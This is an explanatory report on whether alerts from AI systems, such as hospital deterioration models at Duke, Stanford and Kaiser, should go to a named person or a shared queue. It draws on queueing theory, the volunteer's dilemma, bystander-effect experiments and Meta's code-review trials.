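# Who should receive an AI system's alert: a named person or a shared queue

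## What it means to route an AI alert to a person or to a queue

Alert routing is the choice of who receives a warning from an automated system. It matters most when the system can detect that something may be wrong but a human has to judge the warning and, if needed, act on it. Passing such a warning to a human is called escalation. The warning can go to a named person, to a shared queue, or to some mix of the two. Anyone who asks people to oversee an AI system has to make this choice. Hospitals have faced it for decades with abnormal test results and patients whose condition worsens, and now face it with predictive models that issue warnings day and night.

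The alert system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina is typical. Every 20 minutes, a machine-learning model recalculates the risk that each patient on the intermediate-care wards will deteriorate. When the risk crosses a threshold, the software sends a page with the patient's record number, the bed, the time of the calculation and a statement that the patient "is at HIGH risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours". The page gives no reason, though the Duke Institute of Health Innovation, which built the system, wrote in April 2026 that it plans to add some clinical context. Somebody has to read the chart and go to the bed to find out whether anything is wrong.

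### One alert, five routes

Under named routing, the page would go to one identified person whose job is to answer it. The obvious candidate is a member of the primary team, the doctors and nurses already responsible for that patient. Hospitals used this route long before they had predictive models. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* (2016) describes a Canadian teaching ward where a worried nurse first called the junior doctor looking after the patient.

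A broadcast interrupts several people at once with the same page, without singling anyone out. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a very small broadcast at Stanford Hospital, where the alert goes to the patient's nurse and physician together, with instructions to meet and work through a checklist.

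An alert in a pooled queue appears on a shared list, where any member of the group may take it, and doesn't interrupt anyone in particular. The health system Kaiser Permanente uses a pooled queue for the first step at its 21 hospitals in Northern California. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), an account on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, describes one team of specially trained nurses who watch a single dashboard for all the hospitals around the clock.

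Duke sends the alert to an on-duty role, which one person holds per shift. The page goes to the mobile device of the charge nurse on the hospital's Patient Response Team, and the address stays the same when another nurse takes over the role. Similarly, the Canadian ward gave its senior resident a portable phone and told nurses to call that phone instead of the junior doctor.

In two-stage routing, a pool or central reviewer screens every alert and passes on the serious ones. Kaiser's dashboard is the front end of such a system, which *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail. The remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the patient's physician. The physician can start a rescue protocol (including a move to intensive care),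 request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The remote nurses then monitor the record to check that these steps happen.

### Why "named" and "pooled" are not opposites

Most of these arrangements don't fit neatly under either heading. Duke's alert goes to one charge nurse, but the software has no record of who will fill that role on a given night. Stanford's goes to two people who are both responsible for the case. Kaiser's starts in a pool and ends with a particular physician. It helps to ask separately how many people hear of the alert, whether one of them is responsible for it, whether the receiver already knows the patient, and what else the receiver has to do.

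| Deployment | First to hear | One owner? | Already knows the patient? | Other duties | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Patient's nurse and physician | No, two people share it | Yes | Their other patients | Gallo and colleagues |
| Duke | Response team's charge nurse | Yes, whoever holds the post | Not as a rule | Leading the team's shift | Duke Institute of Health Innovation |
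| Kaiser, first stage | Remote nurse team | Only once a nurse takes it | No, works from the chart | Monitoring alerts is the job | PSNet |
| Kaiser, second stage | Hospital's rapid response nurse | Yes | Not as a rule | No regular patients | Escobar and colleagues |

A recipient's other duties probably deserve more attention than they get. A Stanford study plan, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), notes that physician teams there care for 12 patients on average and up to 20, and spend most of the day moving between units, while nurses mostly stay on one. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes an emergency-department alert whose designers chose nurses as recipients for much the same reason. Nurses open charts often, while a physician with 15 to 20 patients may never see a warning that appears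 only inside an open chart. Although the alert went directly to nurses, the routing in practice had two stages, because the nurses decided whether to tell the physician and did so for about 55% of alerts.

Changing where an alert goes nearly always changes several of these properties at once. When the Canadian ward replaced the junior doctor with the senior resident, it changed the receiver's seniority and familiarity with the patient, and it also introduced seven calling criteria. If patients then did better, where the alert went might have had little to do with it. At Duke, an earlier warning score wore out frontline nurses with alarms and failed to reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care. Comparing it with the current system has the same problem, because the two differ in the model as well as the recipient.

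### Failure to rescue, and the two halves of a response

Hospitals worry about this hand-over mainly because of failure to rescue, a measure that came out of surgery. It refers to death after a complication that timely treatment might have reversed. Silber, Williams and colleagues (1992), in *Hospital and patient characteristics associated with death after surgery*, studied 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, who had planned gallbladder or prostate operations. They calculated the share of patients who died, the share who had a complication, and the share of patients with a complication who died, which they named failure to rescue. If 100 patients in 1,000 have a complication and 12 of those 100 die, failure to rescue is 12%.

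Complications turned out to depend mainly on the patient, while failure to rescue depended more on the hospital. In later data on 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery in American hospitals from 2005 to 2007, major complications were nearly as common in the hospitals with the lowest death rates (16.2%) as in those with the highest (18.2%). But a patient with a major complication died 12.5% of the time in the low-mortality hospitals and 21.4% of the time in the high-mortality ones. Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, examined 41,506 Swiss patients and found that hospitals still differed. The odds of death varied by a factor of 3.1 between the best and worst hospitals after adjustment for patients' measured risks.

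None of this shows that routing causes the difference. Tokareva and Romano (2025), in *Failure to Rescue*, list many features of hospitals that rescue more patients, including better nurse staffing, intensive care specialists and overnight cover. They also divide rescue into recognising the complication, relaying the information and reacting to it. In their example, a woman becomes breathless, with a racing heart, two days after a hysterectomy. Staff do not connect the signs with a blood clot in the lung, the tests and treatment come late, and she dies. A good predictive model might have helped staff recognise the clot. Routing an alert is part of relaying the information, which can save the patient only if someone is available who can treat the clot.

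Hospitals built rapid response systems to shorten this path. PSNet's *Rapid Response Systems* (2019) separates a detecting half (the afferent limb) from a responding half (the efferent limb). In the detecting half, ward staff watch for set criteria, such as a heart rate above 140 or below 40, or strong worry about the patient. The responding half is a rapid response team, usually trained in intensive care, that staff can call to any ward patient who is getting worse. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (2019) traces the first such team to Liverpool Hospital in Sydney in 1989. *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications* (2014) records that as these systems spread, hospitals began to use failure to rescue to judge them too, and for all patients.

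A nurse who notices a patient's racing heart is responsible for the problem, at least until calling a doctor. An AI model automates part of this work, but when software detects the racing heart, nobody is responsible for it until a routing rule assigns it to someone.

### Response speed, diffusion of responsibility and alert burden

Response speed covers two intervals, both starting when the alert is sent. Time to acknowledge ends when somebody confirms seeing the alert, and time to act ends when somebody examines the patient, orders a test or starts treatment. A charge nurse can open a page within seconds and reach the bedside an hour later, so a hospital that measures only time to acknowledge may overestimate how quickly it responds. Kaiser's standard for action requires the rapid response nurse to document an assessment and an intervention within three hours of the alert, and PSNet puts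 compliance above 90%. But this standard measures documentation, and Escobar and colleagues could not establish exactly when clinicians acted or what they did.

A Toronto hospital came closer to measuring whether staff acted on alerts with CHARTwatch, a warning system that pages the phones of the medical teams and the charge nurse. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients had their vital signs measured every four hours, as the hospital's protocol required, after about 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% a little over a year later. The software had also delivered the alerts that were not followed by these measurements.

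A fast response matters more when the warning comes late. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. At a high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART and one hour for the Epic Deterioration Index, which Stanford uses. A three-hour response standard would leave ample time for most patients with eCART but would be too slow for at least half of them with the Epic index.

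Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others could act too. It is easy to confuse with overload, since the log of a shared queue shows the same delay whether every nurse was busy or every nurse assumed a colleague would take the alert. Queueing theory deals with overload, and game theory deals with diffusion. Adding staff helps an overloaded pool but might make diffusion worse. Routing the alert to a named person avoids diffusion at the moment of sending, but the response then depends on one person, who may be off shift or at another bedside.

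Alert burden is the number of alerts a person must handle and the time and attention they take. Researchers often count alerts per patient, which allows comparison between hospitals. Kaiser's threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, and CHARTwatch averaged 2.6 a day for 84 patients, which is almost the same rate. A children's intensive care system in *P-WIN deployment* (2026) generated 0.21 alerts per patient per day, about seven times as many. The count per patient is a poor measure of the burden on any one person, because that depends on how the alerts are routed. Duke's charge nurse receives 8.7 pages a day. If the hospital broadcast the same pages to ten nurses, it would cause 87 interruptions a day and detect no more sick patients.

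Software rules also affect the alert burden, whoever receives the alerts. After each page, Duke blocks further pages about that patient for six hours (originally four), and CHARTwatch blocks repeat alerts for 48 hours. A hospital that changes its routing and its blocking period in the same month cannot tell which change affected its nurses.

### How many alerts are real

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern a real problem. It depends on the quality of the model and also on how common the problem is, which has a larger effect than most people expect.

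In the Yale data, 4.6% of ward stays included a deterioration, meaning a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward. At that rate, 46 patients in 1,000 would deteriorate. If a score flags half of them and wrongly flags 8% of the other 954, staff receive 23 real alerts and about 76 false ones, a positive predictive value of 23%. They check a little over four patients for each real case. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, calls this the workup-to-detection ratio. On healthier wards where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same score would flag 5 of them and wrongly flag about 79 others, and the positive predictive value would drop to 6%.

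These invented figures are close to real ones. Edelson and colleagues measured values from 6.3% to 23.3%, depending on the score and the threshold. In Toronto, clinicians asked for no more than two false alerts per true one, and the designers chose a threshold that should have given a value of 40%. In use, the value was about 27%, or nearly three false alerts per true one.

Two-stage routing changes this number for the people at the second stage. Suppose a remote nurse reads the 99 charts and dismisses 57 of the 76 false alerts and, by mistake, one of the 23 true ones. The ward then receives 41 alerts, of which 22 (54%) are true. But the nurse has to read all 99 charts, the ward gets each alert later, and its staff never learn about one sick patient. Routing also can't help patients the model never flags, and Kaiser's model misses about half of deteriorations at its chosen threshold.

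### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can explain why a pool might answer faster or slower than one person, but they rely on assumptions about behaviour that they cannot confirm. Experiments are the cleanest test of diffusion of responsibility because researchers can vary the number of people asked and hold everything else fixed, although a study volunteer lacks the professional duty of a nurse on shift. Randomised trials of hospital alerts can show whether sending an alert helps patients, but provide little evidence about who should receive it unless the researchers randomise the recipient too. Hospital records cover many real alerts, but hospitals tend to introduce a new route together with new staff and training. Escobar and colleagues found fewer deaths where Kaiser's programme was running and could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the cause. Gallo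 and colleagues reduced that problem by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, but they still tested the model, alert and meeting as a package. Surveys and interviews show what staff find burdensome and why they hesitate to call, but are a poor guide to actual response times. Company documents and laws establish who ought to receive a flagged case, but not whether that person answers. Hospital findings should carry over best to AI oversight that involves similar work, with trained people on duty and harm that grows by the hour. They carry over less well to, say, a flagged chatbot conversation, where there may be no equivalent of the bedside nurse who already knows the case.

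## What queueing theory and game theory predict

The standard queueing model predicts that people who share one queue answer alerts sooner than people with separate queues, because nobody sits idle while an alert waits for a colleague. The standard game theory model predicts that sharing a queue also makes people answer less reliably, because each can leave the alert to somebody else. Both effects can occur in the same team at once, and which is larger depends mostly on how busy the team is and how often its members are out of reach.

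### Why a shared list shortens the wait

Suppose four people review an AI system's alerts, which arrive at 16 an hour and take 12 minutes each on average. Their employer could assign each alert to one of them at random, giving each person a private queue, or let all four draw from one shared queue.

The usual model of a private queue is M/M/1. The two Ms stand for "memoryless" and mean that both the gaps between alerts and the time each alert takes vary at random around an average. The 1 is the number of reviewers. If alerts reach a reviewer at a rate of λ per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, the reviewer is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the mean wait before the reviewer opens an alert is:

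mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

Each of the four reviewers gets 4 alerts an hour and can handle 5. They are busy 80% of the time, and the mean wait is 0.8 / (5 − 4) = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes. The wait is this long, even though reviewers are free a fifth of the time, because alerts arrive in random clusters and a reviewer who falls behind can reduce the backlog by only one alert an hour.

For c reviewers on one list, the model is M/M/c, and λ now counts the alerts for the whole team. An alert waits only if it finds all c reviewers busy, and the Erlang C formula gives the chance of that. Write a for λ/μ, the average number of reviewers at work, and ρ for a/c. Then:

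B = (a^c / c!) / (1 − ρ)

chance of waiting = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B)

mean wait = chance of waiting / (cμ − λ)

Here a is 16/5 = 3.2 and 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so B is 21.8 and the other terms total 14.8. The chance of waiting is 21.8/36.6, or 60%, and the mean wait is 0.60 / (20 − 16) = 0.15 hours, about 9 minutes.

Sharing the list reduces the wait in two ways. Fewer alerts have to wait, because a given reviewer is busy 80% of the time but all four are busy at once only 60% of the time. The alerts that do have to wait also wait less, 15 minutes on average instead of 60, because four people work through the backlog together. Harchol-Balter and Scully, in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*, point out that the average wait for these delayed alerts is inversely proportional to the number of servers, which here are the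 reviewers.

Under the staffing rule in Mathijsen's *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017), a team needs enough people for its average workload plus a reserve proportional to the square root of that workload, so the gain from sharing a queue grows with scale. Kaiser's remote nurses, for example, cover 21 hospitals. If each hospital produced just enough alerts to occupy one reviewer, and the reserve equaled the square root of the workload, each would need two reviewers on its own, or 42 in total. A central team would need 21 + √21, or about 26, to give roughly the same chance of an immediate answer.

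A shared queue saves little time when alerts are few. At 2 alerts an hour, the four reviewers with private queues are each busy 10% of the time, and the mean wait is 80 seconds. A shared queue cuts that wait to less than a second. Duke's charge nurse receives even fewer alerts, 8.7 pages a day. If a single nurse took every page and each took 12 minutes, the average page would wait about a minute behind earlier ones. Other work, which the formula leaves out, is much more likely than other alerts to delay that nurse.

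### Slower reviewers and mixed alerts

The calculation also assumes that people work at the same pace with either kind of queue. If sharing a list makes each reviewer 15% slower, so that each handles 4.25 alerts an hour instead of 5, the mean wait in the shared queue rises from 9 minutes to 52, which is longer than the 48 minutes in separate queues. (If "15% slower" means that each alert takes 15% longer, the wait rises to 36 minutes, which is still less than 48.) The two arrangements break even when a shared alert takes about 14 minutes to handle, instead of the usual 12. Two extra minutes make such a difference because they cut the team's capacity from 20 alerts an hour to about 17, when 16 are arriving. If only 2 alerts arrived an hour, the slower team would have almost no queue, but it would still finish the average alert later than the four separate reviewers, after about 14 minutes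 instead of 13.

People might work more slowly from a shared queue for practical reasons. Cattani and Schmidt (2005), in *The Pooling Principle*, note that anyone serving a pooled line has to be ready for every kind of customer, which can lengthen the average service time. A reviewer who may get an alert about any patient in the hospital has to read more of the chart than one who always covers the same ward.

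Workers' motivation may also affect whether pooling helps. *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers* (Armony, Roels and Song, 2021) models workers who choose how fast to work and who care, to varying degrees, about how long their own customers wait and how long the service takes. In this model, most of the benefit of pooling disappears. For a given sense of ownership, total time is almost the same with shared and separate queues. The exception is when workers feel so little ownership that they let themselves run close to full load and also care much more about service time than about waiting time, in which case separate queues are clearly faster. The model does not show how people really behave, but the behavioural experiments in *Humans Are Not Machines* found that a single shared queue slowed workers down, and Song, Armony and Roels (2024) cite field studies in which pooled queues seemed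 less efficient.

Smith and Whitt (1981) proved in *Resource Sharing For Efficiency in Traffic Systems* that combining queues helps when service times follow the same distribution in each, and warned that it can hurt when they don't. For example, suppose one reviewer gets 15 quick alerts an hour at 2 minutes each, and another gets one hour-long case every two hours. Both are busy half the time, and the quick alerts wait 2 minutes on average. If the two reviewers share a queue, both will be busy with hour-long cases about a tenth of the time, and quick alerts that arrive then will wait half an hour or more. That alone raises the average wait for quick alerts above 3 minutes. The long cases wait less because either reviewer can take them. Whether sharing is better overall depends on which kind of alert is more urgent, which mean waiting time doesn't measure.

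Erlang C also assumes that each free reviewer takes exactly one alert. *One at a Time?* (2026) models a shared pool in which workers assign cases to themselves and can take several at once. If a reviewer claims three alerts and opens one, the other two wait in a private queue, where idle colleagues can't take them.

### The volunteer's dilemma

All of these models assume that someone who is free will pick up the next alert. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced a game of the same name that drops this assumption. Each of N people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who acts loses K. If at least one person acts, everyone receives a benefit U, and if nobody acts, everyone receives nothing. U is larger than K, so a person alone would act.

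For a reviewer, K is the time an alert takes and the interruption to other work. U is how much the reviewer cares that somebody deals with the alert, which may be far less than the patient's stake.

The best outcome is for exactly one person to act, but the game has N such equilibria and gives identical people no way to choose among them. What remains is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone ignores the alert with the same probability q. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, sets out the derivation. A person who acts gets U − K for certain. A person who ignores the alert gets U unless all the others ignore it too, which is worth U × (1 − q^(N−1)). People are willing to mix between the two only if these are equal, so:

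q^(N−1) = K/U, and therefore q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts when all N people ignore the alert:

chance that nobody acts = q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

If the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 1% for two people, 5.6% for five and 8.1% for twelve. It stays below 10% however large the group becomes, because the exponent approaches 1.

| People who could act | Each one acts (K/U = 0.1) | Nobody acts (K/U = 0.1) | Nobody acts (K/U = 0.4) |
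|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 16% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 32% |
| 12 | 19% | 8.1% | 37% |

The last column shows the effect of false alarms. Suppose K/U is 0.1 for an alert that is certainly real. If only one alert in four is real, roughly the rate in Toronto, the expected benefit of answering falls to a quarter and K/U rises to 0.4. For a group of five, the chance that nobody acts then rises from 5.6% to 32%. In this model, a low positive predictive value does more harm than a large group.

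These figures are probably too pessimistic about real people. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that in experiments each person does volunteer less in a larger group, but that the experiments typically don't find the predicted fall in the chance that anyone acts. This may be partly because some people like to be the one who helps. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) put between 15% and 36% of participants in this category, depending on the cost of helping and whether helpers got public credit. If a fifth of staff are like this, a group of five has a 33% chance of containing none of them and a group of twelve only 7%, so a larger pool would be safer in this respect. In a theoretical analysis, *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) similarly found that the chance that somebody acts can rise with group size when people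 are uncertain enough about each other's costs and benefits.

### Absence against diffusion

Named routing avoids the dilemma but fails whenever the named person is out of reach, while the pool fails at the rate in the table. The break-even absence rate is:

absence rate = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

When K/U is 0.1, a named person does better than a pool of two only if they are absent for less than 1% of alerts. The limit is 5.6% against a pool of five and 8.1% against a pool of twelve. If alerts are equally likely at any time in a 12-hour shift, the person can be out of reach for about 7, 40 and 58 minutes respectively. A nurse whose half-hour meal break nobody covers would use 30 of the roughly 40 minutes allowed against a pool of five.

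The game assumes that members of the pool are never absent, but adding absences changes little. If people know how often their colleagues are away but not who is away at the moment, those present act more often in equilibrium, just enough to keep the chance that someone acts the same. For a pool of five with K/U at 0.1, this holds until each member is away 56% of the time.

False alarms raise the break-even point considerably. When K/U is 0.4, a named person could be out of reach for nearly four hours of a 12-hour shift and still do as well as a pool of five. But the named person also has to find the alert worth answering. Under the same assumptions, once fewer than one alert in ten is real, K exceeds U and nobody has a reason to act, alone or in a group. One score in the Yale comparison fell below that rate at one threshold. Professional duty should keep a nurse answering well past this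 point, but the model can include duty only by making U larger.

### How many interruptions each route causes

If a system sends A alerts an hour to a team of N people, named routing with an even split interrupts each person A/N times an hour. Broadcasting every alert interrupts each person A times an hour, for a team total of N × A interruptions. A pooled queue interrupts nobody, but team members have to keep checking it.

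| Route, for a team of four | At 16 alerts an hour | At 2 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Named routing, even split | 4 interruptions each | 1 each every two hours |
| On-duty role | 16 for the holder, none for the others | 2 for the holder, none for the others |
| Broadcast | 16 each, 64 in all | 2 each, 8 in all |
| Pooled queue, with a look every 10 minutes | No interruptions, 6 looks each | No interruptions, 6 looks each |

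In the busy team, broadcasting every alert can use up all of the reviewers' spare time. Each reviewer already spends 48 minutes of every hour on 4 alerts. If a reviewer needs one minute to open each of the other 12 and see that a colleague has it, those checks take up the remaining 12 minutes. With no spare time left, the backlog grows without limit.

In the quiet team, the pool is the wasteful arrangement. Its members together check the list 24 times an hour to find 2 alerts. If they check at unrelated moments, an alert goes unseen for 2 minutes on average, which is longer than the 80 seconds pooling could have saved. The software could notify everyone of each new alert, but that would interrupt people just as a broadcast does. Checking adds little burden when watching the list is somebody's whole job, as it is for Kaiser's remote nurses.

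### Bursts, familiarity and second chances

Alerts in a hospital or a data centre don't arrive independently. A faulty sensor or a software update can set off dozens at once. Kingman's approximation, which Harchol-Balter and Scully present for a single queue, shows the effect on waiting:

mean wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (variability of gaps + variability of review times)/2 × mean review time

Each variability is a variance divided by the square of the mean, and equals 1 in the M/M/1 model. For one reviewer in the example, the formula gives 4 × 1 × 12 = 48 minutes, as before. If bursts raise the variability of the gaps between alerts to 4, the wait becomes 120 minutes. A shared list helps as long as the bursts hit different reviewers at different times. When one fault sends alerts to all four reviewers at once, no colleague is idle and pooling helps much less.

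People also differ in skill and in how well they know the patient. In their queueing theory paper *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, Mandelbaum and Reiman advise care when pooling specialised servers. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, such differences can help. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, argue that if one member visibly finds it easier to act or benefits more from acting, a group of any size can settle on that person without communicating. The patient's own nurse is such a person, because they can judge the alert without reading the chart from the start. But the unequal game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the best-placed person acts least often. Diekmann gives the example of three bystanders at a lake, where the two who can't swim are more likely to jump in than the one who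 can. The experiment in the same paper contradicted that prediction.

Some alerts need more than one person, like Stanford's, which asks a nurse and a physician to meet. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, show that when a task needs several volunteers, larger groups still succeed less often, even in the best symmetric equilibrium. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody volunteers, since no one can complete the task alone. Nöldeke and Peña assume that members cannot tell whose turn it is, but acknowledge that this fails when the same people meet repeatedly. This matters for colleagues on a ward, who can take turns.

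The basic dilemma also gives everyone a single chance to decide, whereas an ignored alert on a real list is still there ten minutes later. Weesie explains that people who can see that nobody has acted are playing a waiting game, in which each person weighs the harm of further delay against the chance that a colleague will step in. Failure then means a late response. Suppose that delay shrinks all the payoffs by about 10% an hour and K/U is again 0.1. In the symmetric equilibrium, the mean delay is 33 minutes for two people and 53 for five, and it stays below 67 for any number. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) has a case in which some people may place no value on the outcome, and the loss from delay then doesn't depend on the number of people. The delay can disappear if acting is clearly less of a burden for one person than for the others. According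 to *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020), Weesie proved in 1993 that this person then acts at once.

### What a rota changes

A rota settles whose turn it is, which removes diffusion of responsibility and leaves absence as the main risk. Its effect on waiting depends on what rotates. If the software assigns alerts to the four reviewers in strict order, each gets every fourth alert, and the variability of the gaps between one person's alerts falls from 1 to a quarter. Kingman's formula then gives a mean wait of about 30 minutes, compared with 48 for random assignment and 9 for a shared list. The wait is longer than with a shared list because the software still assigns alerts to people who are busy. In return, every alert has an owner and each reviewer gets 4 interruptions an hour.

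If the duty rotates by shift instead, one person receives every alert during the shift. At 16 alerts an hour, someone who can handle 5 cannot keep up. At 2 an hour, the mean wait is 8 minutes and the other three reviewers are not interrupted. A rota does not help with a burst of alerts, and unless it follows patient assignments, alerts no longer go to the person who knows the patient.

### What a timeout changes

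A timeout passes the alert to a fallback recipient if the named person hasn't acknowledged it within, say, five minutes. Suppose each person is out of reach 10% of the time. If their absences are independent, 1% of alerts go unanswered, compared with 10% for a named person alone and 5.6% for the pool of five. The timeout delays one alert in ten by five minutes, an average of half a minute per alert, and causes about 10% more interruptions than naming one person with no fallback. However, the absences may not be independent. If one cardiac arrest tends to occupy both people, so that the fallback is missing half the time when the named person is, the failure rate rises to 5%, only slightly below the pool's 5.6%.

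For a busy team, a timeout also works as a partial pool, because an alert stuck in one person's queue can move to a colleague who is free. Cattani and Schmidt cite work on call centres in which a little flexibility of this kind helped a lot. But a timeout doesn't add capacity, so passing an alert on doesn't help when a burst has filled every queue. With private queues and 16 alerts an hour, about two-thirds of alerts would wait more than ten minutes, so a ten-minute limit would pass most of them on and interrupt people twice for the same alerts. At 2 alerts an hour, about 5% would wait that long.

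A timeout gives the named person less reason to respond, because they know the alert will pass to someone else. Suppose the fallback is unreachable 5% of the time and the extra delay reduces the benefit of a response, U, by 1%. By ignoring the alert, the named person risks losing about 6% of U but avoids the effort of responding, K, which is 10% of U. A purely self-interested person would therefore let the alert lapse. Sending a reminder to a whole pool can also weaken the incentive to respond. If five people fail to act 5.6% of the time and a reminder gave them a second, independent chance, the failure rate would drop to 0.3%, but people who expect a reminder have less reason to answer the first alert.

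The remedy in the model is to penalize the named person for a lapse. In this example, the penalty has to exceed 4% of U. It might be enough to log who let an alert expire and have a manager read the log.

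## Experiments on asking one person or a group

In spring 2023 Meta ran a randomised trial in which some code review requests to a team also went to a named person. In code review, a second engineer reads a proposed change to the company's software before the company uses it. The author of the change chooses the reviewers, and can choose a whole team if they don't know whom to ask or don't mind who answers. The review software then notifies the team by e-mail or chat, and one reviewer's approval is enough. A request to a team is therefore a mix of a pooled queue and a broadcast.

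### Adding a name to a team

Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that when a code change was sent to a team for review, team members were leaving it to each other. They split about 12,500 code authors evenly into two groups. In the control group, requests to a team stayed as they were. In the other group, the software ranked suitable reviewers, picked one of the top three at random and assigned that person by name. Time in review fell by 11.6%. This measure includes the time a change is waiting for a reviewer or being read, but not the time the author takes to make corrections.

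The named reviewers didn't seem to be rushing, since the time they spent looking at each change did not differ significantly between the groups. One engineer worried that the new assignments would take time away from other reviews, but the researchers found no significant slowdown in changes that already had an individual reviewer. Meta then adopted the rule for all changes that authors send only to a team.

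The team stayed on the request throughout, so the trial tested adding a named reviewer rather than replacing the team with one. If the named reviewer was on holiday, a colleague could still step in. The trial therefore did not expose authors to the main risk of named routing, which is that a request goes unanswered because the only person who received it is away.

The trial also changed more than whether a request went to a person or a group. The ranking relied mostly on how long a person had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews that person was usually assigned. The named reviewer was therefore likely to be active and familiar with the author's work, and may have come from outside the team. An earlier trial at Meta suggests that a better match alone doesn't explain the gain. A new recommender, tested on 82,000 changes in spring 2022, raised the share of changes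 reviewed by one of its top three candidates from 59% to 73%, but time in review didn't change significantly. This is weak evidence, because authors clicked on a suggested name for only about a fifth of the changes.

Another reason for caution about the 11.6% is that the researchers randomised authors, but the same reviewers served both groups. If reviewers turned first to the requests that named them, the control group's team requests would have waited longer than usual, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of naming someone every time. The figure is also an average, which can fall while the slowest responses, the ones that matter most for hospital alerts, stay as slow as before.

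### Sending work to the least busy person

If naming someone helps, it seems sensible to name whoever has the most time. Meta tested a version of this idea with 28,000 authors in winter 2023. Its new recommender lowered the score of anyone who had spent a lot of time reviewing in the past week. It could only reorder the five best candidates, and the author still chose the reviewer.

This method cut the recent workload of the top-ranked candidate by 73% on past data, but by only 18% in the trial. Developers selected the top suggestion for 20% of changes, down from 30% with the old ranking. When the top candidate had time but too little experience with the code, they went further down the list. Time in review didn't change significantly. Rigby and colleagues note that Microsoft had reported reviews 14% to 21% faster after a similar change, while Ericsson saw no benefit and decided not to adopt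 it.

A hospital that spreads alerts evenly could have the same problem. If nurses can pass an alert to a more experienced colleague, that colleague may end up with most of the work anyway. If they can't, some alerts will stay with nurses who are free but unable to judge them.

### One listener or five

Meta's researchers took their idea from the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help when others are present. In the classic experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students at New York University in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One was of a student who mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went silent after about two minutes. The researchers timed how long the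 real student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

When students thought nobody else was listening, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut out, and the average response time was 52 seconds. When they thought one other person was listening, 62% reported it in that time, and the average was 93 seconds. When they thought four others were listening, 31% did, and the average was 166 seconds. The experiment was small, with 13 students in the last group, but the differences were too large to attribute to chance.

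The students couldn't find out what the others were doing. Staff are in the same position when a shared list doesn't show whether a colleague has opened an alert. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still torn about what to do. Every student who came out did so within three minutes, although the researchers allowed six. If staff behave similarly, a group that has ignored an urgent alert for a few minutes may go on ignoring it, which is an argument for a short timeout.

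### E-mails to one person or many

E-mail experiments are closer to alert routing, because researchers can change the recipient list without changing the message. Barron and Yechiam (2002) e-mailed people to ask whether a university had a biology faculty, addressing the message either to one person or to five. People who got the message alone replied more often and more helpfully. Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) describe that experiment in *Electronic Helping Behavior* and tested longer lists themselves. They e-mailed 400 students to ask for the university library's web address. Of the students who were the only recipient, 38% replied, compared with 33% when there was one other recipient and 14% when there were either 14 or 49 others.

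Replies therefore didn't fall steadily as the list grew. Adding a second recipient made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring for a two-person broadcast like Stanford's. But with 100 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop. Among students who replied, list length had no detectable effect on how much help they gave.

The kind of request also matters. Lewis and colleagues (2004) sent a survey using the same four list lengths and found no significant difference in response rates. Blair and colleagues report a likely reason, which is that people know surveys need many respondents, so even a lone recipient assumes that others have been asked. An alert is more like the library question, because one good response is enough.

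Another survey shows why it helps to measure time to act as well as time to acknowledge. Yechiam and Barron (2003) found that nearly 17% of people they contacted individually opened a questionnaire, compared with 6% of people on mailing lists. But 50% of the list members who opened it finished it, compared with 36% of the individuals. Overall, about 6% of the individuals and 3% of the list members completed it, so writing to individuals increased completions by a smaller factor than it increased openings.

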